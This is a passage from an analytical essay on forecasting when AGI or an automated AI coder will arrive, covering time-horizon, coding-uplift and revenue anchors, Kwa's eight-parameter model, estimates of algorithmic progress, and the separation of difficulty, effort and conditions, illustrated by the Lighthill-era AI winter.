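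In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The model takes forecasts of the leading company's computing power and human workforce as given, and uses a version of Jones's equation to convert research into better software. It represents difficulty mainly through the required level and how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The December version based the required level on time horizons. In August 2026, the team added coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives.

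#### Time horizons

The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how long the time horizon currently takes to double.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing, and work out how much of that growth goes with each doubling.
3. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.
4. Count the doublings that remain and add up the effective compute they require.

Suppose the horizon has to double ten more times and currently doubles every four months. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, each doubling takes a third of an order of magnitude, and all ten take 3.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year instead, each doubling takes 0.4 and all ten take 4. The benchmark results are the same in both cases, but the second estimate of difficulty is about five times the first. The estimate of required input therefore depends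 on a judgement about how much input developers have been supplying.

The AI Futures Project's original calculation assumed that progress was running at the rate human researchers would have achieved without AI. By August, the team thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably, so it changed the calculation. Under the old assumption, the model would have underestimated the growth in effective compute behind recent time horizons, and therefore the effective compute still needed for an Automated Coder.

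The horizon an Automated Coder needs is also a guess. Kokotajlo first put it at three years of skilled human work, completed with 80% reliability. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Lifland has defended a requirement of about 130 years, which is seven doublings more than one year and would take over two years longer to reach at a steady four months per doubling.

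Later doublings of the time horizon may be easier than earlier ones. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon has to become infinite at some point, and steady doubling would never make it infinite. The team therefore preferred a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before.

Small differences in how much each doubling is assumed to take have large effects on the total. Suppose the next doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude and an Automated Coder needs twenty doublings. The total is 6 orders of magnitude if every doubling takes the same amount, but only 2.6 if each takes 10% less than the last. In the second case, even an infinite horizon would take only 3. Past results may fit both assumptions about equally well, because the two differ mostly in later doublings.

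Kokotajlo tested this with his own settings in December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that switching to a purely exponential trend delayed his date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, the date moved up to 2030. In February 2026, METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, in which its researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that time horizons were defined well enough to determine the parameter's value.

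The measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo noted that the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, a model that gets better at some tasks can occasionally receive a shorter time horizon. Longer tasks also cost more to build and test, so he worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the trend was bending upwards, and the estimate of difficulty depends on that.

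#### Coding uplift

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help and an uplift of 2 means twice the speed, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The AI Futures Project offers a simple forecast in which this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates for August 2026 were:

- a current uplift of 2
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one
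- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder

The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts an Automated Coder in spring 2028. The full model implies an uplift of 32 in its median case, which would delay that date by less than four months. By comparison, the plausible time horizons for an Automated Coder run from one year to more than a century, and some people doubt that any finite horizon would be enough.

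Kokotajlo's round number for the current uplift is very uncertain. He treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its results were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. With the other two settings unchanged, an Automated Coder would arrive in about 13 months if the current uplift is 4, and in about 44 months if it is 1.04.

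Kokotajlo also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. But the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this raised the estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher he respected, thought the doubling time was longer.

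Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the doubling time is still right. But the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Two such figures are weak evidence for a growth rate.

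The team still gave uplift more weight than the other two anchors, time horizons and revenue, because it thought the value corresponding to an Automated Coder was clearer for uplift. It also expected uplift minus one to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do, so a superexponential trend would matter less. It acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure. In December, Kokotajlo had said that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed.

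The simple forecast doesn't separate difficulty from effort, because its doubling time, like that of time horizons, reflects both. The full model separates them by using a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. Today's uplift fixes one point on the curve, and the current doubling time fixes how steeply it rises. The team can then read off the effective compute at which AI working alone would match human coders working alone. If data-centre construction slows, the model forecasts that AI will reach that level later, but doesn't change the level.

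#### Revenue

The revenue anchor uses what customers pay for AI as a measure of how capable it has become. The team relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Team members then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and use that guess to estimate the corresponding index score and effective compute.

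Revenue is easy to observe but a poor measure of difficulty, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. A recession or a price war could cut revenue without making coding any harder to automate. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for these influences by assuming that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

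All three anchors gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out the results, so he found the agreement striking and became somewhat more confident. The team acknowledged that its members could have been unconsciously biased, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift forecast before choosing his uplift parameters.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. Each anchor sets only the required level of effective compute. The same forecasts of computing power and labour then determine when developers reach that level, so an error in them would shift all three dates together. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the August update, noted that the team hadn't revised those forecasts since December and that he now expected more investment in AI. He could make this point about effort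 without reopening the argument over which anchor to use.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was hard to understand and depended too much on time horizons. His alternative has eight parameters and predicts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

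f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, C is computing power and L is human labour. Effective compute is C × S. The share of tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f is one half. The function σ is S-shaped and turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

The first equation extends Jones's by adding computing power as a second input and having AI take over a share f of the tasks. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when f is 50% and ten times as many when f is 90%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add to research.

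The second equation gives the share of the work AI can do at a given level of effective compute. A high v means small improvements automate many more tasks.

| Quantity | Assumption in Kwa's model | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour, L(t) | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Effort |
| Computing power, C(t) | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 | Effort and conditions |
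| β, how fast software gains become harder | 0.3 to 1 | Difficulty |
| 1/v, how slowly capability turns into automation | 1.5 to 4.2 | Difficulty |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50%, which fixes E once v is known | Difficulty |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | How effort becomes progress |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | How effort becomes progress |
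| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year | Starting pace |

Under these assumptions, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v) for f to rise from 50% to 99%. That factor is about a thousand at the low end of Kwa's range for 1/v and about 240 million at the high end. In January 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the required growth would take less than three years at the low end and about seven and a half at the high end.

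Kwa ran the model many times with different values from these ranges. His summary gives a median date of late 2032 for 99% automation, while his later discussion gives mid-2032. He made several cautious choices, such as never letting AI automate every task. But he spent only about 15 hours on the project, described his parameter values as educated guesses and put little weight on the exact date.

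He then fixed one parameter at a time, let the others vary and recorded the median date of 99% automation. Higher β and higher 1/v delayed it the most. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. Fixing 1/v pushed the median past 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6, a value at which effective compute must grow about 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Labour's share of returns mattered little because AI-assisted labour and computing power were both growing quickly.

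Kwa's test doesn't show that difficulty matters more than effort. He gave β and v wide ranges but gave human labour and computing power a single path each, so the test couldn't show what would happen if investment collapsed. He expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or somebody deliberately slowed it. His description of a wall includes slower growth in computing power and labour from about 2030.

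Forecasters also cannot easily check the two influential parameters against history because, as Kwa pointed out in the METR note, AI automated very little AI research before 2025. He suggested estimating v from repeated uplift studies, or by giving older models the tasks people now give to newer ones. Both methods would measure automation more directly than time horizons do, but neither would show whether the last few per cent of tasks follow the same curve as the first half.

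### When a new method changes the requirement

These estimates all describe the input needed to reach AGI by a particular route. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train it with 2020 methods, then adjusted for progress after 2020. Davidson's compute-centric framework explicitly assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, without a new algorithmic paradigm. The AI Futures Model extrapolates trends from systems built in much the same way.

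Effective compute can account for ordinary improvements, because a method that achieves the same results with less computing power doesn't change the amount of effective compute required. But "the same results" has to mean the same score on some test. A method could cut the computing power needed for coding ability tenfold without helping a model learn on the job, so the method's value would depend on which ability the forecaster measured. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this, and called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

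Kokotajlo named two abilities that current systems might lack: learning continuously from experience and learning from small amounts of data. He thought AI might automate most AI research without either. But suppose AGI needs continuous learning and current methods can't produce it at any scale. The effective compute required for AGI would then be infinite, even though coding scores and revenue could keep rising. If someone then found a method that worked, the requirement would suddenly become finite, and trends in coding wouldn't have shown how close that discovery was.

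A forecaster could instead define difficulty as the least input that any route to AGI requires, including the research needed to find that route. That definition would still apply if researchers discovered a new method, but no benchmark measures it. Davidson's comparison with other ambitious technologies covers every route, because it counts success however researchers achieve it. But the resulting estimate is much vaguer, and forecasters can do little to narrow it by studying today's AI systems.

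## Can difficulty be told apart from effort?

Estimating difficulty from AI performance requires an assumption about how much input produced that performance. This assumption is hard to check because everything that might explain recent progress has grown at the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is also about 3.3-fold a year.

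Computing power, staff and spending each follow a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. A straight-line trend in capability therefore fits any of them, or the calendar, about equally well.

Suppose compute has grown tenfold a year while the time horizon has tripled every year. One forecaster thinks the horizon triples whenever compute rises tenfold, and that nothing else matters. Another thinks it triples every year because researchers keep having ideas, however much compute they use. Both views fit the past perfectly, and so does any mixture of them. Now suppose compute growth slows to tenfold every two years, and AGI needs a horizon 81 times longer, which is four triplings. The first forecaster expects AGI in eight years, and the second still expects it in four.

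They also disagree about difficulty. The first would say that AGI requires 10,000 times more compute, while the second can't express the requirement in compute at all. Another few years of steady growth wouldn't settle the argument, because compute would keep rising with time and the new data would fit both views. They need an event that breaks this pattern, or an experiment that changes either compute or time and holds the other fixed.

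### Evidence from older technologies

The same problem arises with the cost of manufactured goods. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under a generalised version of *Moore's law*, it falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much is produced. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the earlier part of a technology's history, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

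Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because production had usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by a fifth, costs also fall by a fifth every three years. Both laws give the same forecast as long as that growth continues, so the choice between them matters mainly for predicting what would happen if investment stalled.

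Lower costs can also cause higher production, rather than the reverse, because they attract more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used the Second World War to get around both problems. The military ordered equipment for the war whether or not the equipment had become cheaper. Wartime production also changed so abruptly that it no longer rose steadily over time. The researchers attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated production experience and to a trend over time that was independent of experience.

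There is no reason to expect the same even split for neural networks. But forecasters could look for a similar shock to AI, one that changes effort for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. The recent rise in investment is a poor candidate because investors were partly responding to improvements in AI.

Another approach is to measure research effort directly and compare it with the progress made. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

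These figures give a rough value for β, the term in the Jones equation that describes how quickly further improvements become harder. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about twenty times in four decades. Effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Assuming no work was duplicated, β is about 0.2. Chips became harder to improve, but slowly compared with how much they improved.

This calculation measures difficulty, but it assumes that the researchers counted were responsible for all the progress. If some of that progress came from advances in other fields, the industry's researchers achieved less than the calculation assumes, so improving chips was harder than β implies.

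### Time horizons and computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress in AI. They started from the observation that METR's time horizon and the total compute used for research and development had each grown at a constant rate. To show this for compute, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings, and converted the dollars into numbers of calculations.

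They then assumed that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the Jones equation, with compute for experiments in place of researchers. The argument has four steps.

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon's growth rate is then γ times the combined growth rates of training compute and algorithms.
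2. If new improvements keep getting harder to find, algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experiments keep growing. Their growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments add.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g. The time horizon therefore grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
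4. Since the time horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Calendar time doesn't appear in the result because the second assumption leaves it out. If algorithms improved by a fixed percentage every year regardless of compute, the past trends would be just as straight, but halving g would cut the growth of the time horizon by less than half. The causal claim therefore comes from the model of research, and the parallel trends can't confirm it.

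#### Testing the model on two families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. For most of the comparison, they estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

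If the theory is right, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

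Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude, but they didn't consider it decisive because it comes from only two families.

The test also can't show whether more experiments would have produced better algorithms, which is the main causal question. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it measures the effect of extra training compute.

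#### The effect of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under these assumptions, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

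Leaving human researchers out of the model may not matter much. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added them and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If falling investment also slowed hiring, the reduction would move back towards 50%.

A more serious limitation is that the model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster without needing more compute. The projected delays would be too long if that happened, and too short if extra compute gradually became less useful, as the flattening in the data weakly suggests. Allowing for this decline in usefulness lengthened the projected delay in AI completing one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

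The stylized fact about time horizons also looks less secure now. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models had improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Their method often gave false positives on simulated data, but METR's time horizons showed a similar acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute for experiments may still have grown, but the simple proportional rule doesn't predict a sudden gain from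 a new method.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers separate the contributions of compute and algorithms by estimating how much extra compute alone would have improved AI, then crediting algorithms with the rest of the improvement. Using this method, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given time horizon by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

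The result depends heavily on the estimated benefit of compute. Ho and colleagues measured that benefit in three Llama families, because models in the same family share algorithms and data. They then estimated how much the best models had improved beyond what their compute would explain. Using the Llama 2 estimate, they found a gain of fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 estimate was lower, so they attributed more of the improvement to algorithms and found a gain of twentyfold. Their central estimate was sixfold, within a range from one (no progress) to fifty.

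Companies' choices can also distort these estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms also use more compute, a statistical model will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. But a company that is already ahead because of its algorithms may decide it doesn't need a larger training run, which would bias the estimate the other way. In simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of a moderate correlation between algorithm quality and compute.

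*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, gave a central estimate of threefold progress a year. Controlled experiments found that extra data helped far more than the paper's estimates implied. As a first pass, Whitfill suggested that the paper might overstate the growth rate about ninefold. That would reduce the annual gain from threefold to about 13%, although other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

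Whitfill proposed assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an event that changes compute without changing algorithms. Such an event would help separate their effects on AI progress, as the war helped separate the influences on manufacturing costs.

#### Gains that depend on scale

Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from spending on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations. Most innovations saved little compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind current language models, saved proportionally more compute as models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times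 as much to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the much larger training runs of 2023. They estimated that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3,360 since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from changes whose benefits grow with compute, mainly the transformer.

Suppose a developer adopted the transformer in 2017, never had another idea and kept buying more compute. Its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with the original transformer. A forecaster who attributed the yearly gain to new ideas would wrongly expect it to continue if compute stopped growing.

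The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI noted that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the experiments. Anson Ho thought better data was at least as plausible an explanation for much of the progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation directly. They took a public model design and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of design and data. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Because Patel and Han chose the compute budgets, companies' choices couldn't bias the comparison. But their models were too small to show many of the gains that appear only at scale, and they covered only *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model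 learns from a large body of text.

#### What the uncertainty does to a forecast

The available estimates differ in what they measure as well as in their results:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold | Not stated |
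| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute needed for a given time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute needed for a given benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Similar estimates can be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the compute required halves every six to eight months, but two are for training a model and the third is for running one.

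These differences matter little to a forecaster who expects every trend to continue. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies the gains from hardware, investment and algorithms to get a single growth rate for effective compute, about tenfold a year. But that rate doesn't show how much of the growth depends on buying more compute.

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in five years on current trends, with training compute growing fivefold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute would then grow tenfold to thirtyfold a year, so the forecast implies that AGI requires between 100,000 and about 24 million times as much effective compute as today. The same date is therefore consistent with estimates of difficulty that differ by a factor of more than 200.

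If training compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, AGI takes about 17 years if that rate is twofold a year and nine and a half years if it is sixfold. Both estimates are too short if much of the algorithmic gain came from growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how quickly AI research becomes harder. Cunningham and colleagues propose dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, assuming that both rates are steady. If effort grows threefold a year and no work is duplicated, a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency again implies a β of about 1. A tenfold gain implies a β of about 0.5, which means that further improvements become harder to find much more slowly.

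Better data could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, separate figures for researchers and engineers, and research spending broken down by input. They found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that help with research. Publishing these figures would make effort easier to measure, but companies would still need experiments to show its effects.

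### Ideas that have to come in order

All of these models assume that developers can reach AGI sooner by supplying more of something. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, doubts this in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He expects AGI to come from combining significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or universal computation. He thinks some of these ideas are still missing, and that many can't be discovered until others have been.

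He was responding to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that developers had been increasing compute four times as fast as during most of AI's history. Shulman reasoned that they were therefore passing quickly through the range of inputs AGI might require, so its chance of arriving in any given year was unusually high. Cotton-Barratt's flat distribution leads to the same conclusion.

Benson-Tilsen accepted the logic only if developers were increasing every necessary input. He thought original thinking about intelligence was one such input and was growing much more slowly. Many new researchers think alike, and many work on scaling up or varying existing ideas. Adding people also barely speeds up work that has to happen in sequence.

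To model this, he suggested starting with a mixture of *Erlang distributions*, which describe how long it takes to complete several steps in a row when each takes a random amount of time. If AGI needs five more insights and each takes five years on average, the expected wait is 25 years. He would then stretch the distribution according to how many people are doing original research.

In his view, the number of people therefore still matters, but probably not much. This corresponds to a λ close to zero in the Jones equation, where λ is what *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. With λ at 0.1, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 7%, which shortens the 25-year wait to about 23 years. If researchers could share the work perfectly, doubling their number would halve the wait.

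Benson-Tilsen's view gives forecasters a reason to separate difficulty from effort, even though he thinks extra effort helps little. He disliked giving a single probability for AGI because it combines questions he has models of with questions he doesn't. His example was how many people will be doing original research relevant to AGI in 15 years, which he considered largely social.

The history of AI offers some support for the idea that a few insights matter most. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of their estimated gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. But we can't tell from a single breakthrough whether a larger field would have made it sooner.

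A constant pace of discovery in a growing field could mean that ideas have to be found in order, or that they keep getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded. A sudden increase in the number of researchers would distinguish the two. If new ideas are harder to find but people can still work in parallel, doubling the number of researchers should nearly double the pace at first, with the gain fading later. If ideas have to be found in order, the pace should hardly change even at first.

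AI systems that do research could provide that sudden increase. A company could double the number of AI systems working on a problem, hold the compute for experiments fixed and see whether progress speeds up. It would have to test faster systems separately, because one that thinks ten times as fast as a person might shorten every step even if extra copies don't help. Forecasters would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant idea. Benson-Tilsen expects much current research to refine existing ideas, so a faster rise in benchmark scores alone wouldn't prove him wrong.

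## Can effort be told apart from conditions?

Aird's own doubt was about a different pair of factors, effort and conditions. We can't tell from progress in AI how much each contributed, because progress depends only on their product, useful input X = E × C. If a developer spends twice as much and each dollar buys half as much, X stays the same, and so does the probability of AGI by any date. Even a forecaster who knew the full history of X couldn't tell high spending under bad conditions from modest spending under good ones.

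She therefore has to measure one of the two directly, and effort is easier to measure because companies keep accounts of what they spend and whom they employ. With access to those accounts, she can divide X by E to get C. She mostly needs records to separate past effort from past conditions, whereas separating difficulty from effort takes an experiment or a shock such as the war.

Conditions (C) are a remainder, though, covering everything that affects the result and that the forecaster hasn't already counted as effort (E). Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips in each of two years, and chip prices halve in between. A forecaster who measures effort in dollars will say that effort stayed flat and conditions became twice as good, while one who measures it in chips will say that effort doubled and conditions stayed flat. Both are correct, so they can seem to disagree about whether conditions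 matter even though they agree about everything that happened.

### Spending and the price of computing power

The cleanest case is computing power, where the split is an identity:

training compute = spending × computing power per dollar

The amount of computation bought is, by definition, spending divided by the price of computation. Spending can be measured from company budgets, and the price of computation from chip prices. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of higher spending and cheaper computation can be added together. In Davidson's conservative case, the 22-fold rise in spending contributes 1.3 orders of magnitude and the 100-fold fall in the price of computation contributes 2, so cheaper computation accounts for 60% of the growth. In his aggressive case, where spending is much higher, it accounts for just under a third.

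The identity stays true even if the two terms influence each other, as they probably do. Developers who all order chips at once can push prices up, and Wright's law suggests that larger production runs eventually push them down. This doesn't matter for dividing up past growth, but a forecaster who doubles her estimate of future spending can't assume that prices will stay the same.

### Aird's seven factors

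Aird's list had seven entries, and he warned that some might overlap. *Investment in AI research*, including government funding, is effort by definition. *Moore's-law trends* change what a given budget buys, so they are conditions. An AI company that designs its own chips blurs the distinction a little, because it spends part of its budget on making computation cheaper. A forecaster who counts that part as effort shouldn't also expect it to pay for training.

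*Breakthroughs in other technologies* mostly change the yield. Cheaper power plants, for example, would let the same budget run more chips. Aird added that a breakthrough might instead reduce the value of AI research. If another technology did the job that investors had hoped AI would do, they would have less reason to pay for AI, so effort would fall even though each dollar would buy as much progress as before.

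*The number of labs* can change the yield while total spending stays the same. If ten companies equally split a budget that one company used to have, each can afford a training run only a tenth as large. C then falls tenfold if a forecaster defines X as the largest training run, but if X is total researcher-years, C hardly changes, apart from the effect of any work the companies duplicate. Competition between the ten may also attract more money, which would raise effort.

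Regulation is the clearest example of something that can change both effort and conditions. Suppose a new safety rule requires developers to use a fifth of their computing power for testing, and investors respond by cutting budgets by 30%. Effort falls to 0.7 of its old level and the yield to 0.8, so X falls to 0.56. A forecaster who treated regulation purely as a condition would expect X to fall only to 0.8.

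Entering the rule under both headings can also make a forecast too narrow, even if the forecaster gives each effect the right probability. If the rule has a 50% chance of passing, X has a 50% chance of falling to 0.56. But if she treats the testing burden and the budget cut as unrelated events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of 0.56 in her forecast drops to 25%, because half the time only one of them happens.

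*Military interest* in AI also affects both effort and conditions. Aird thought it might lead governments to nationalise labs or create their own. A government that regards AI as a key weapon might pay for more research than investors would. It could also make that research more productive by giving developers priority for chips and electricity, or less productive by classifying results so that researchers elsewhere can't build on them.

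The last entry, *another AI winter*, differs in kind from the other six. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest, so the name describes a fall in effort but not its cause. A forecaster who adds the probability of a winter to separate probabilities of disappointing results, a recession and hostile regulation may be counting the same events twice.

### Three tests

Three questions help to decide where a factor belongs and how to forecast it.

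1. *Who decides it?* What developers and their funders choose to put in is effort, and what other people or nature determine is a condition. Governments are awkward here, because they can both fund research and restrict it.
2. *Can one change while the other stays fixed?* Chip prices can halve while a company's budget stays the same, so a forecaster can sensibly vary one without the other.
3. *Do the two share a cause?* If they do, she can still define them separately, but she has to forecast them together, as with the safety rule.

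### The AI winter after the Lighthill report

Edinburgh University was one of the few places in the world working on AI in the 1960s (Williams, Galanos and Yang, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, 2024). A large grant from Britain's Science Research Council (SRC) paid for much of the work. By the early 1970s, the SRC was worried that British AI research wasn't delivering the promised results, according to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025). The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also pressing for money to buy expensive American computers. The SRC asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who didn't work on AI, to review the field.

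Lighthill spent two months on the review, which the SRC published in 1973 with other researchers' comments in what became the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He saw value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but he doubted that AI held together as a single field. The work meant to connect the two, mostly on robots, had disappointed him most. He singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As knowledge accumulates, the number of ways to combine it grows so fast that it can quickly cancel out the benefit of a faster computer. This claim about difficulty made bigger computers look like a poor investment.

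Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly. An overview included with later copies of the *Lighthill Report* described a loss of confidence among British academics and at the SRC that lasted almost a decade. Williams and colleagues found that by 1979 Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff.

The SRC decided how much money to provide, so the cuts were a fall in effort. Official opinion looks more like a condition, but the SRC influenced that too. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) showed that the council had given the apparently independent report a preliminary steer. Opinion and funding were also unlikely to change separately. A council that had lost confidence in AI would hardly have kept paying for it, and disappointing results had contributed to both the doubts and the cuts.

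Suppose a forecaster in 1970 gave a 20% chance each to disappointing results, hostile official opinion and a loss of funding. If she treated them as independent, she would have put the chance of all three at 0.8%. But the right figure was close to 20% if disappointing results were almost sure to bring the other two.

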